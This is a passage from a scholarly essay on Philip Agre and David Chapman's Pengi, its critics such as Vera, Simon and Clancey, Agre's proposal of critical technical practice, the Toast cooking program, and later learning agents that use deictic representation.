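| Fills in variables with particular objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovers if something moves unexpectedly | No | Yes | Often |

So two of the ideas in Pengi, acting on the current situation and describing things by their role, had an orthodox precedent. But Simon's program still used variables. One of its rules was about moving "disk k" to "peg A", and the program had to fill in which disk and peg. Pengi's fixed wires did not need this step, and removing it was the main technical purpose of deictic representation. Vera and Simon noticed the difference but treated it as irrelevant to whether Pengi used symbols. They were probably right, but the difference matters to an engineer who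 has to build the circuit.

They also reported that people new to the puzzle often use the perceptual strategy and shift toward the recursive one as they improve. This counts against the view that skill always replaces planning. But the disks stay where the player puts them, so the Tower of Hanoi suits a planner far better than Pengo does.

Vera had also worked with Bonnie John and Newell on a program that modeled an expert player of the video game Super Mario Bros. 3. The program was built with Soar, a standard symbolic system, and used expressions such as "closest-enemy". It shows that researchers could use Pengi's way of describing objects in a conventional program without changing their view of the mind. Because it came after Pengi, it doesn't show that Pengi's approach was already familiar when Pengi appeared.

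### The replies to Vera and Simon

The journal *Cognitive Science* published several replies in the same issue. In his reply, *The Symbolic Worldview*, Agre objected that Vera and Simon had translated other people's ideas into their own vocabulary and then concluded that these ideas contained nothing new. AI researchers had responded to Agre's programs in the same way.

Suchman's disagreement was about what plans do for people. Vera and Simon had attacked a passage about canoeing in her 1987 book, in which she wrote that in the rapids "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. They replied that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids, and that a good plan includes ways to recover from going off course. Suchman did think the plan was useful, because it helped the canoeist get into a good position to use those skills. Vera and Simon mentioned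 this in a footnote and treated it as a partial retreat. If a plan can include whatever the canoeist does to recover, the two sides disagree more about what to call a plan than about canoeing.

William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems, attacked the definition of a symbol system most directly. In *Situated Action* (1993), he complained that it puts vending machines, cats and people in the same category, and asked, "What then does 'symbol system' explain?" Knowing that two designs are both symbol systems doesn't help a roboticist choose between them.

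Clancey also thought that Vera and Simon had confused representations that a person reads and interprets, such as a recipe, with structures in the brain that a scientist finds to correspond to something outside it. The brain's owner does not read those structures. Vera and Simon had said that DNA represents information symbolically, and Clancey replied that it does so only for the scientist. Maturana had said much the same about the frog and the fly. In Pengi's case, "the-bee-I-am-attacking" was a phrase for Agre and Chapman to read, while the circuit had only a wire that was on or off.

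But by Clancey's own theory, Pengi belonged with the conventional machines and was a poor example of an alternative to them. He held that people learn in every act of perceiving, and that the brain forms new structures as it goes along instead of retrieving old ones. Pengi's wiring was fixed, and it did not learn.

### Whether any program could be an alternative

A simple thermostat is a useful test of Vera and Simon's definition. Its metal strip bends as the room gets colder and eventually switches on the heating, so the strip's position varies with the temperature and affects what the device does. But the thermostat has no memory in which to store and rearrange symbols, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude it.

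Vera and Simon did not read it so strictly. They agreed that when a connection between a stimulus and a response is simply wired in, there is no need to think of the connection as symbolized. But they said that the incoming impulse still denotes its cause, and that there is every reason to call such impulses symbols. They also called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", though by their own account the robots did not keep information after using it. They believed that Navlab's neural network was symbolic too, but did not argue for this.

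On that reading, any machine counts as a symbol system if its internal signals vary with its surroundings and affect what it does. A machine without such signals could not respond to anything and could hardly be intelligent, so no working program could count as an alternative. Vera and Simon presented the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system as a hypothesis, but if no program could contradict it, it is closer to a definition. Their verdict that Pengi was nothing new followed from that definition, and they would have reached the same verdict about almost any program.

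They could fairly answer that some of their opponents had first claimed that situated action does without symbols or internal representations, without saying what they meant by either. If "symbol" has no agreed meaning, we can't judge a program by whether it has symbols. It is more informative to ask whether a program stores a sequence of actions, gives objects permanent names or has to fill in variables. Pengi did none of these things, and avoiding all three at once was new, although avoiding some of them was not.

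### Brooks's robots

Brooks wanted robots that could move around an ordinary office. He built them in layers, and made each layer work before adding the next. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. About once a second, it mapped the distances measured by the robot's sonar. One simple component used the map to halt the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated every nearby object on the map as if it were pushing the robot away, added up the pushes and turned the robot in the resulting direction. The second layer made the robot wander, and the third made it explore by heading for distant places.

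Each layer had its own connection to the sensors and could act without the others. A higher layer could override some signals in a lower one, for example by replacing a random direction with the direction of a place worth exploring. If a person stepped in front of the robot on its way there, the lowest layer still stopped it. The robot had no plan to revise, and no part of it kept a description of the whole office.

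Brooks published the design in 1986, a year before the Pengi paper. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he briefly said that his approach was not German philosophy. He acknowledged certain similarities to work inspired by Heidegger, and gave Agre and Chapman as his example, but wrote that his own work did not have that inspiration and was based "purely on engineering considerations".

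Brooks's position was less extreme than the title of that article suggests. Jordanous's history of the idea, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". The sonar map is an obvious example. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concluded that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it in lacking central control. Pengi was more traditional in that respect, since all its decisions went through one central circuit.

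Chapman wrote that in 1985 several researchers, including him, had independently realized that activity does not require plans. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling also designed agents as circuits, but they used mathematical logic to prove what information a machine's internal states carried about the world. Nilsson had helped invent the kind of planning that Agre and Chapman were rejecting, and he saw its limitations without needing Heidegger. By the end of the 1980s, he was proposing circuits that would choose each action directly and call on a planner when necessary.

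### Why so many people cited Pengi

Many researchers cited the Pengi paper, which Agre later attributed to a change in Pentagon strategy more than to the paper's merits. The Pentagon was funding AI through its Strategic Computing Initiative, and its strategy was shifting toward autonomous battlefield robots. Pengi's way of acting in a changing environment happened to suit that goal. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the AI community soon agreed that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". According to Agre, he and Chapman had little to do with this, and most of what they did was disruptive.

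Planning researchers had their own reasons to look for something new. In October 1987, DARPA sponsored a workshop in Santa Cruz to identify new directions in planning. One session dealt with most planners' assumption of complete knowledge of the world, a problem that anyone who had tried to control a real robot would have recognized.

The name "reactive planning" also suggests how little of the philosophy people adopted along with the program. Chapman insisted that Pengi involved no plans and that it was a mistake to call it reactive. People who cited it as reactive planning may have learned a useful technique from it, but their citations can't be used to measure Heidegger's influence.

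Military money does not explain why Agre and Chapman designed Pengi as they did. Agre had a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, for his first five years of graduate study, and ARPA paid him afterward. He spent many months of his graduate studies reading phenomenology and literary theory. The fellowship gave him the freedom to do this and did not require him to reach particular conclusions. ARPA also helped fund Vera and Simon's article, so its support did not commit anyone to one side. Agre still wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced his work without his noticing, and said he could not know.

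### What the philosophy contributed

Brooks, Rosenschein, Kaelbling and Nilsson show that researchers could give up stored plans and central world models without Heidegger, so in that sense the philosophy was unnecessary. Even the idea that complicated behavior can come from a simple agent in a complicated place was available elsewhere. Agre and Chapman illustrated it with Simon's example of an ant crossing uneven ground.

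The philosophy may still have made a difference to Agre, since two people can arrive at similar designs for different reasons and Brooks could speak only for himself. Brooks also worked in the same laboratory and commented on a draft of Chapman's reply to Ginsberg, so ideas may have passed between the two projects in conversation. But Agre traced his intuitions to his notebooks, which limits how much credit Heidegger can receive.

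Deictic representation is the part of Pengi with the best claim to a philosophical origin, and Brooks's robots had nothing quite like it. But Simon's "largest blocking disk", which came from research on problem solving, was close. Other researchers could also use the idea without its philosophical background. By 1989 Devika Subramanian and John Woodfill had worked out a version in the situation calculus, McCarthy's logical notation for actions.

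Philosophy had a clearer effect on how Agre judged Pengi after it worked. Ginsberg asked whether the approach could handle harder problems, and Vera and Simon asked whether it used symbols. Neither question would have led anyone to Agre's own objection about the view from above. He raised it because he wanted a program that was involved in its surroundings as people are, not just one that played the game well.

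## Agre's proposal: philosophical criticism as part of technical work

Agre found a fault in Pengi that its critics had missed, and he traced it to an assumption he had absorbed as a student. He came to think that AI researchers should examine their own programs this way as a matter of course. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) told how he had reached this view. He argued for it at greater length in *Computation and Human Experience*, which came out the same year. The argument has four steps:

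1. Mistaken ideas about human life cause technical difficulties that keep coming back.
2. Researchers who do not notice these ideas treat the difficulties as ordinary engineering problems.
3. They cannot use a criticism that reaches them in another field's vocabulary.
4. The people who build the systems therefore have to do the criticism themselves, while building.

### False ideas and failing programs

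*Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masís, 2014) discusses a passage in which Agre wrote that "AI is philosophy underneath." He meant that AI researchers inherit philosophers' systems, often without knowing it, and try to turn them into working programs. Descartes could prescribe elaborate rules for thinking because he did not have to say what mechanism would follow them. An AI researcher has to specify that mechanism, so a flaw that Descartes could ignore may stop the program from working.

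Agre compared the failure of an AI program to a reductio ad absurdum, in which a mathematician assumes something, derives an impossible result and rejects the assumption. The comparison overstates what a failure can show, because a mathematician knows which assumption is being tested, while a program contains many decisions. Agre himself noted that programmers make some of them arbitrarily just to get the program running. A program may fail because of a false picture of the mind, a careless shortcut or a slow computer.

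Agre knew how hard it is to notice an inherited idea. As a graduate student he looked for a thesis topic in concept learning, in which a program learns a general category from examples. Whatever approach he tried, he arrived at a mathematical structure that other researchers had already worked out. The possible definitions of a concept form a lattice, with "block" above "red block" and "red block" above "large red block", and a program learns by moving through the lattice as examples come in. Agre later decided that this result was inescapable for anyone who shared the field's ideas about concepts and evidence. At the time, he could not see that these ideas might have been different. People in this position, he wrote, will interpret trouble in their work "as technical difficulties and not as symptoms of a deeper, substantive problem".

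Outside critics had pointed to deeper problems, but Agre reported that most AI researchers could not understand Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores. He blamed both sides. Researchers tried to read every description of human experience as the specification of a machine. A programmer who reads that a cook uses judgment will look for a procedure called "judgment", find none, and suspect the writer of mysticism. The critics read every program as a statement of its author's philosophy. But programs are also full of simplifications and stopgaps that their authors are not committed to, so many researchers did not believe they held the views under attack.

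It does not strictly follow that builders must do their own criticism, since a philosopher could learn to program or work with someone who can. Agre's further reason for wanting builders to do it was that research develops out of a designer's own practical work. An outside theory can discredit what the designer learns from that work as easily as the field's habits can steer it.

### The two faces of "planning"

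Agre distinguished two senses in which an AI program can "work". In the narrow sense, it does what its mathematical specification requires. The names of its parts make no difference, and programmers often test procedures using nonsense words, such as "blort" and "quux" at MIT. In the broad sense, a program works only if people can describe its operation in ordinary words such as "planning" or "learning", and other researchers accept the description.

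A word like "planning" therefore has both a formal definition and a looser everyday meaning, and researchers benefit from having both. Suppose someone writing a story-telling program finds a good way to backtrack, or return to undo an earlier choice. The technique may also be useful in medical diagnosis and product design, because people can describe those as series of choices too. The formal definition allows a computer to carry out the technique, and the everyday meaning helps researchers think of new places to try it.

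The same looseness makes some disagreements nearly impossible to express. When Agre said that people do not live by planning, he meant that they do not construct something like a computer program and then run it. His colleagues thought he was denying that any coherent process orders human actions. To them this sounded like behaviorism, the school of psychology that had avoided talk of mental processes and that AI's founders had rebelled against. The term "world model" caused the same confusion, because people could stretch it to cover any alternative a critic proposed.

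In 1981, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe a procedure by the ability its author hopes it has. Agre thought such warnings had little effect because researchers were still rewarded for pairing a mechanism with an appealing description. He did not accuse anyone of deception. In *Metaphor in practice*, the second chapter of his book, Agre (1997) predicted trouble for any technical community that believes its language is precise and formally well defined. He thought his own new vocabulary should be examined too.

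### "What's your alternative?"

Agre's colleagues told him that if his ideas were any good, he would write programs that solved problems better than anybody else's. Papert had wanted the same from Dreyfus. Agre objected that if every paper must present a new working system, many valuable criticisms will go unpublished.

He also thought AI researchers moved between science and engineering without noticing. They made claims about knowledge and language, which a critic can ordinarily dispute by pointing to bad reasoning or contrary evidence. But when someone did, the researchers often answered as engineers, for whom only usefulness counts. If pressed, they would say their programs exhibited knowledge in general and not human knowledge, and then go on comparing the programs with people. Agre exempted Newell and Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon from this complaint. Elsewhere he often met an explicit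 rule against criticizing other people's work, under which the only legitimate argument was "my system performs better than your system on problem X".

His most original objection is that even if the critic builds a new program, the critic still has to use the field's language to disagree with that language. Other researchers can describe the program as having knowledge and executing plans, and conclude that it is nothing new, much as Vera and Simon did with Pengi.

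This is a good answer to the verdict "nothing new" but a weaker one to the demand for better performance, because a program that clearly outperforms its rivals does so however people describe it. Agre compared Pengi with a planner only on paper.

Agre gave four reasons why alternatives are hard to create. Researchers rarely see all the assumptions behind their methods. Agre himself took several years to notice that RA and Pengi both had an overhead view of their worlds. Someone with a new intuition must still turn it into a technique, which took him many months of moving back and forth between his notebooks and possible programs. Colleagues may then describe the technique in the old vocabulary until it no longer looks new. Finally, as with Pengi, the standard methods that a new technique depends on may pull it back toward the old approach. Critical reflection can help people notice assumptions,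 but it does little to supply the supporting methods a new technique needs. Those take years to build, and two graduate students could not replace all of a field's methods.

### From revolution to "complex engagement"

Agre went to MIT knowing little besides mathematics and computing. During graduate school he took a year off to travel and read, but he still could not follow serious writing in nontechnical fields. He had learned from his technical training to see language as either formally precise or hopelessly vague, and to believe that the only worthwhile thing to do with vague language was to formalize it.

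Once Agre stopped translating Heidegger into mechanisms, he had to use the vocabulary before he knew what sort of meaning it had, and he remembered the experience as vertigo. One example is the claim that a builder hardly notices the hammer. Readers can check this as a description by hammering, but if they take it as a specification, they will look for the component that hides the hammer. Agre also had to get used to a different standard of precision, because a description of experience can be more or less accurate, while a single gap ruins a formal proof.

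Agre used a method from Foucault to examine AI's own ideas. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault suggested that when two schools disagree, a historian should ask whether they belong to a single way of thinking and how it arose. Agre applied this to behaviorism and the psychology of mental processes that replaced it. He found Foucault easier to absorb than other theorists because the book's structural style resembled technical thought. The method of criticism Agre recommended to engineers owes at least as much to Foucault as to Heidegger, who gave him a way to describe everyday activity.

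"When I first started trying to reform AI, I believed in revolutions," Agre wrote. In his view, most of what was wrong with AI followed from one metaphor, mentalism, in which the mind is an inner space set apart from an outside world. He thought researchers could discard the existing work and rebuild the field from interactionism, which begins with people already involved in familiar surroundings. During this period, he urged Heidegger's philosophy on colleagues who did not want to hear about it.

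Agre gave up on revolution after studying what had gone wrong with RA and Pengi. He had meant both programs to break with the old methods, but both repeated some of the old confusions. He concluded that he could no more discard his training than decide to stop being American and start being Thai, and that people who simply start over will reproduce the old troubles in a form that is harder to recognize. He recommended "complex engagement, not a clean break" instead. He wrote that when AI researchers call an innovation nothing new, they will be partly right and partly wrong, and that it takes a great deal of work to find out where they are right.

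For a time Agre described this work as hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts, with a failing program as the text. But that suggested a solitary reader, and people do technical work in communities whose members disagree. Agre found it hardest to stay constructive with researchers whose basic commitments he thought were wildly mistaken. He decided to stop judging their projects by whether they agreed with him, and to judge them by how rigorously they struggled with the difficulties built into their own designs.

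### The procedure, applied to a tower of blocks

Agre described a cycle that a researcher can follow when a project seems to depend on a false idea about people. One such idea is that people act by making a complete plan and then carrying it out. Agre associated this idea with a view of the world as basically hostile, in which a rational person has to foresee nearly every difficulty.

| Step | What the researcher does | Planning a tower of blocks |
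|---|---|---|
| Predict | Work out what trouble the false idea should cause in practice | A program that decides everything beforehand should run into trouble when it acts, because it cannot foresee every change |
| Look | Search for this trouble in real programs, including places where it may be hard to see | In a typical demonstration only the robot's hand moves the blocks, so the plan succeeds. If someone puts C back on A, the stored plan fails |
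| Reinterpret | Ask which idea lies behind the trouble, without declaring all of AI refuted | One engineer adds a monitor that checks each step and calls for a new plan. Another questions the separation of deciding from acting |
| Rebuild | Write a program based on the revised idea, and see where it gets stuck | RA decides afresh at each moment. But what it has worked out about block A does not carry over to block B |

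Agre wrote in his preface that "the only way out of a technical impasse is through it," and he hoped that each impasse would be more instructive than the last. RA's trouble with names led him to deictic representation, and then to another impasse, Pengi's view from above.

If the predicted trouble does not appear, Agre advised asking why researchers might have overlooked it. A critic can abuse this advice to protect any prediction. The blocks example suggests a reasonable limit, which is that the critic should say exactly what is hiding the trouble and then change the experiment to reveal it. In this case, the critic would let a second person touch the blocks and, if the program still coped, accept that the prediction was wrong.

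The example simplifies the history, and someone who already knows the outcome can easily fill in the first row. Nilsson, for example, recognized the limitations of stored plans without help from Heidegger. Dreyfus offers a better test of prediction because he made his claims in advance. He foresaw the problem of relevance but was wrong about chess.

The procedure also includes no rule for when a researcher should stop patching and start rethinking. A monitor is a good repair if it works and needs no further repairs. Agre's approach becomes attractive when each repair creates a need for another, and researchers have to judge when that has happened. In the book's conclusion, Agre (1997) conceded that "no finite procedure can make this cycle of diagnosis and revision wholly routine". He trusted a practitioner's cultivated awareness of language more than any theory.

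### Can a method work if its picture of people is false?

Deep Blue won at chess by examining far more positions than any person could, and nobody had to believe that Kasparov did the same. This is an objection to Agre's initial claim that false ideas about people cause trouble in technical work, but his account of AI's early test problems suggests a reply. In logic and puzzles, a program's symbols can capture everything about an object that could affect the result. A list of chess pieces and their squares leaves out almost nothing that matters to the game, so a false idea about how people deal with objects does little harm. It might do a lot of harm in a kitchen. The reply is reasonable, but it limits Agre's initial claim to some tasks, and the critic has to say which ones before seeing the results.

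Agre went further in his preface, writing that such ideas also lead to trouble in projects that use them only as hints for purely technical ends. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because an engineer who starts from a false idea can keep whatever works and drop the rest. Agre himself described AI researchers as pragmatic in this way.

Agre also had a moral aim, to confront prestigious technical methods that "falsify and distort human experience". A method could do that and still work perfectly. A philosopher's complaint about it might then be justified, but engineers would never encounter it as a technical problem.

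Masís raises a different difficulty, that the philosophy may be lost when someone tries to program it. He argues that human existence is open, because people partly make themselves what they are, and that no program can capture this. He quotes a lecture in which Heidegger denied that he had ever meant to define human beings by their skill with cutlery or trams. This counts against the claim that Pengi put Heidegger's philosophy into a machine. It counts less against Agre's procedure, in which the philosophy only has to help someone find and explain a failure. Masís thinks Agre's most important insight is his demand that engineers notice their metaphors.

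### Does the criticism survive inside the field?

Someone who works within a field to change it may end up contributing to it without changing it. Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015), report that AI researchers eagerly adopted the techniques in the Pengi paper and ignored the new account of human activity behind them. Agre's answer was that the criticism was a contribution of its own. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that engineers would come to see the philosophy as technically relevant, because if the criticism is a separate contribution, an engineer can use the program and ignore the criticism.

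Khovanskaya and colleagues describe similar losses in their own field, human–computer interaction, where critical technical practice was better received than in AI. The designer William Gaver had developed "cultural probes", packets of playful tasks that people complete at home, partly to challenge the idea that designers can study users objectively. Other researchers soon tried to improve the probes and turned them into something closer to an ordinary behavioral study. Khovanskaya and colleagues think the danger is smaller in their field than in AI, because their field has an established community of researchers with critical training. Sengers and others in human–computer interaction had also extended Agre's idea by using criticism throughout a design project, not only when it gets stuck.

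Researchers in their field usually have to show that a system works by studying the people who use it, a complication Agre did not face. Affector, which Sengers helped build, was a video link between two friends' offices that altered the picture according to sensor readings. The system did not try to identify emotions, because its designers wanted the friends to interpret the altered pictures themselves. The designers were also the users, which colleagues might have dismissed as unscientific, so they kept a diary and had a third member of the team act as an outside evaluator. Khovanskaya and colleagues conclude that researchers probably have more freedom in what they design than in how they evaluate it. Evaluation criteria may therefore be the hardest item to change on Agre's list.

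### Criticism from within and from without

Masís, citing a 1995 article by Phoebe Sengers, describes two kinds of criticism that Agre appears to mix. Critics inside a science accept its basic methods and dispute particular claims, while critics outside it hold that all scientific claims depend on the culture that produced them. The two seem to conflict in Agre's case, because he treated failing programs as evidence but also held that a program's success depends partly on what other researchers agree to say about it.

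Agre's reply was that engineers meet real limits, but always through the tools, institutions and descriptions of their time. His two senses of "working" help make this position consistent. A robot that drops the block has failed under any description, but whether a robot that stacks the block has "planned" depends on how people use the word. Agre can therefore combine the two kinds of criticism as long as he relies on failures that redescription can't remove. Pengi's view from above is a weaker example, since the program played reasonably well and only someone with Agre's aims would count the view as a fault.

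Sengers (1999), in *Practices for a Machine Culture*, made a practical case for combining cultural criticism with computer science, since neither field's methods are sufficient alone. Cultural critics can explain how a society's unspoken ideas favor some technologies over others, but they have little influence over engineers and sometimes misunderstand what engineers do. Computer scientists know what they can build but are not trained to ask whether they should build it.

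Sengers had already tried the combination in her research on software characters. Programmers usually assembled such characters from separate behaviors, and the characters tended to jump between them in ways viewers could not follow. She traced this to the assumption that a designer can divide a creature's activity into independent parts, and she added transitions that let viewers see why a character was changing what it did. This is a clearer case than Pengi, because any designer of characters would want to avoid confusing viewers. In *Michael Mateas responds*, Mateas counts both her approach and his own use of AI in art as critical technical practice. One of his works is a sculpture of an office plant that responds physically to the content of incoming email.

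Combining technical work with criticism is also difficult personally. Agre wrote that it requires a split identity, as both builder and critic, and a career and colleagues that support both roles. Technical readers expect to learn what a machine can do and how to replicate it, while critical readers expect an argument about concepts. Agre spent years revising his book for both groups and predicted that it would satisfy nobody. Papers still cite his call, including *Abstracted Away* (2026), which concerns AI research communities. But by the time he published it, Agre had become a social scientist, and he wrote that he was probably no longer following the middle way he recommended.

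## Later technical uses: lifeworld analysis and deictic representation in learning agents

Pengi was not really a test of Agre's observation that familiar, well-ordered places make activity easier. In the 1990s, Agre and the computer scientist Ian Horswill expressed this idea mathematically and in a program that cooked breakfast. Meanwhile, other researchers experimented with learning programs that used deictic representation, Pengi's way of picking things out by their role in what the agent is doing.

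### Embodiment and embedding

In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill distinguished an agent's embodiment from its embedding. Embodiment is the agent's life as a body, which can look in only one direction at a time and reach only what is near, so a cook cannot watch the stove and the toaster at once. Embedding is the agent's place among customs, tools, habitual paths and other agents, which lets the same cook find the butter without searching.

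Describing an environment as a lifeworld means describing the customs, tools and arrangements that make activity in it easy. For example, hospital staff can't see whether an instrument is sterile, so they treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and as dirty if it is in the trash. They also disinfect surfaces regularly, whether or not the surfaces need it. Dreyfus had asked how people manage without checking every fact that might matter. They manage here partly because other people have arranged the place beforehand.

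Agre and Horswill took the word "lifeworld" from the phenomenological sociology of Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann, and they do not cite Heidegger. They also drew on Herbert Simon, whose colleagues and methods Agre had often criticized. Simon had argued in 1947 that organizations help people with limited powers of reasoning make good decisions by dividing up the work and fixing procedures. Agre and Horswill called Newell and Simon's way of analyzing a task "phenomenological" because it describes the world in terms of the differences that matter to a particular agent. They kept this part of the analysis and dropped the assumption that the agent searches through possible solutions.

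### A kitchen that keeps track of the cooking

The mathematics starts with an environment, E = (S, A), where S is the set of its possible states and A is the set of possible actions. An action is a function from states to states. A policy is a function from states to actions, and it solves a problem if following it eventually leads to a goal state. A policy describes an agent's behavior without specifying the machinery that produces it.

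An egg for scrambling goes through four states: fresh, broken, beaten and cooked. In each state, only one action moves it forward, so the policy is a short list. A slice of bread goes from fresh to toasted to buttered. Together they have 4 × 3 = 12 combined states, but the cook doesn't need a rule for each one. The cook can work on either item without changing the other, so the environment factors into an egg and a slice of bread. Ten items with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states, but the cook needs at most 40 rules. If all ten items are eggs, four rules are enough. Ginsberg had asked anyone who relied on such structure to show that it existed, and Agre and Horswill did this for one kind of kitchen.

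Factoring can fail, as when a single switch reverses two lamps at once. If one lamp is on and the other is off, flipping the switch will never turn both on, although each lamp would be easy to manage alone. So the cook needs a way to leave a finished item as it is while working on another.

A reduction simplifies an environment by ignoring some of its details. Let π be a function that turns each state of the real kitchen into a state of a simpler one. It is a reduction if every action *a* in the simple kitchen has a counterpart *a′* in the real one such that, for every real state *s′*,

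π(*a′*(*s′*)) = *a*(π(*s′*))

In other words, acting and then ignoring the details gives the same result as ignoring the details and then acting. Take a kitchen with two eggs, and let π keep only the state of the left egg. From (broken, fresh), beating the left egg gives (beaten, fresh), which π reduces to "beaten". Applying π first gives "broken", and beating that egg also gives "beaten". A policy for the one-egg kitchen therefore works in this kitchen too. The frame problem, in its broad sense, is about knowing what one may ignore, and in this small case one can prove that the right egg may be ignored.

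Tools such as a whisk add little difficulty. Agre and Horswill defined a tool as something the cook can return to its ready state without changing anything else. If the whisk is dirty, the cook washes it and carries on as if it had been clean all along.

But the cook also has to know which egg to work on. Suppose the telephone rings just after the cook has put a beaten egg in the pan. Even with no memory, the cook can come back, see the egg there, and heat it. The egg's position shows that it belongs to the current task, and its condition shows what to do next. Agre and Horswill compared several such conventions.

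| Convention | An egg belongs to the current task if | How the convention can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its shell is broken | An egg cracks by accident |
| Place | It is on the counter or in the pan, not in the refrigerator | Someone leaves a spare egg on the counter |
| Gaze | The cook is looking at it | The cook has to look at something else |

The cook also needs a rule for choosing among several eggs. Always taking the leftmost unfinished egg works, because the cook finishes it before starting another. If the supply of eggs is endless, a cook who chooses in no particular order might keep starting new ones and never finish any.

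### Toast

Agre and Horswill's program, Toast, simulated a short-order cook. At each clock tick, it chose something that was already cooking and looked up the next action. If the necessary tools were clean, it performed the action; otherwise it cleaned one of the dirty ones. Toast stored no plan and no model of the kitchen.

In one run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up. It overlapped these jobs without working out a schedule. It beat the eggs and put butter in a pan. While the butter melted, it started the toaster and began setting the table. When the slice popped up, Toast buttered it and then poured the omelette. Later it interrupted its work on the pancake batter to fold the omelette.

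Agre and Horswill had written many versions of Toast that seemed similar to them but had very different control structures and needed different proofs of correctness. Some versions recognized an egg in use by its state, others by its location. A version could wash its tools or keep taking clean ones. The analysis showed that these versions followed the same basic policy but differed in the conventions that connected it to the kitchen. Any series of reductions from the full kitchen to the one-egg kitchen gave a correct program.

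The proofs assume that the cook can always do nothing without changing the state, which Agre and Horswill admitted was "not a trivial assumption". It fails for pancakes, which burn if the cook leaves them. The proof for overlapping tasks guarantees that the cook will get back to each one eventually, but that may be too late for a pancake. The Toast program also ran in a simulation, so it did not have to recognize a beaten egg from a camera image.

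A reader can check these proofs without knowing any philosophy. Agre and Horswill used "ready-to-hand" only once, in their conclusion, without a reference. They were explaining that their mathematics did not cover the unusual ways people also use things, such as prying off a lid with a spoon handle. By then, research on how agents depend on their surroundings had a place in mainstream AI. Agre's *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency* (1995) introduced a special double volume of *Artificial Intelligence* on the subject, whose contributors used a wide variety of methods.

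### Different situations that look the same

David Chapman had already developed Pengi's ideas further in Sonja, a program that played a video game and took advice from a person. Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, described how Sonja handled "Go in and get the amulet" with three amulets on the screen. It looked for one inside the room, ignored a closer one outside, and killed a ghost blocking the doorway before going in. Chapman justified the design with evidence about human vision and the brain.

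Sonja's programmer, like Pengi's, decided where the program should look. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) wanted a program to learn this by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually estimates how much reward each will lead to. They cited Agre and Chapman and adopted deictic representation for practical reasons. A learner that registers only a few relevant objects has far fewer situations to learn about, and it makes more realistic demands on vision. Their simulated robot had two markers, a 20-bit input and 14 possible commands, six of which only moved its attention.

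The drawback is that different situations can look the same to the agent, a problem Whitehead and Ballard called perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and has to decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

Whitehead and Ballard showed why this disrupts learning, using an example that amounts to a corridor with places numbered 0 to 7. The agent receives a reward of 5,000 at place 7, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.8. For an agent that walks straight to place 7, a place *d* steps away is worth 5,000 × 0.8^(*d*−1), so place 2 is worth 2,048 and place 5 is worth 4,000.

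Now suppose that places 2 and 5 look the same, so the agent has a single estimate, V, for both. It values place 4 at 0.8V because place 4 is one step before place 5. At place 3, it therefore goes left to place 2, away from the reward, instead of right to place 4. As it keeps turning back, it rarely reaches place 5, so V falls and going right looks better again. The agent never settles on a policy, even though going right is always correct.

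Whitehead and Ballard's solution was to have the agent look around before each physical action. It made four perceptual moves, collected up to five views of the same scene and normally used the one with the highest estimate. If that estimate proved too high, the agent reset it to zero. In a world without chance events, a view that confuses two situations will eventually produce an overestimate, while a view that shows what matters can become reliable.

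They tested this on piles of four blocks, from which the agent had to pick up the green one after removing anything on top of it. At first it used nearly all of the 30 steps allowed for each pile. After several hundred piles, it needed just under 12 on average, about 25 percent more than the minimum. It did almost as well when they added up to 20 irrelevant blocks, as a deictic representation should allow.

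But the method could not learn Ginsberg's "fruitcake" problem, which Chapman's Blockhead had solved. Four markers can show at most that four of the nine letters are in the right place, so no single view shows that the word is complete. Blockhead did not need such a view because Chapman had worked out its procedure.

### The thing that didn't work

Few experiments had yet tested whether deictic representation helps a learner. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, compared it with giving every block a name. They expected deictic representation to help because what an agent learned about one block would carry over to any other block in the same role.

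The agent again had to uncover a green block and pick it up. The naming agent could perceive the color and position of every block. The deictic agents had a focus of attention and one other marker. One received the color of the block in focus, and the other received the colors of both marked blocks. Finney and colleagues deliberately did not tailor the agents' senses and actions to the task.

| | First set-up | With one more block |
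|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of the blocks | 12 | 60 |
| Possible observations, naming agent | About 10 billion | About 3 trillion |
| Possible observations, deictic agents | 512 or 4,096 | 512 or 4,096 |
| Actions, naming agent | 5 | 6 |
| Actions, deictic agents | 12 | 12 |

Despite these figures, the deictic agents learned less well than the naming agent when both used neural networks, and the additional block made them worse. A different learning method, which built a tree of relevant distinctions, helped the deictic agents at first. But the trees grew until they reached a limit set by the computer's memory, and the agents never fully learned the task.

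Finney and colleagues traced part of the trouble to exploration, since a learner has to try some actions at random. A random action could move a deictic agent's focus, so that the command "pick up" then applied to a different block. When they changed this command to always take the top block of the stack, and removed two commands for moving markers, the deictic agents learned as fast as the naming agent and slightly faster with the additional block. But fitting the actions to the task made the agents less flexible.

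The more serious problem was memory. An agent looking at a red block needs to know whether the green block is under it. If it has just looked up from the green block, it can tell. If it was looking at the table and then searched for something red, its record of past actions may not help, however long. To learn good habits of looking, the agent needs an informative history, which it can't get without those habits.

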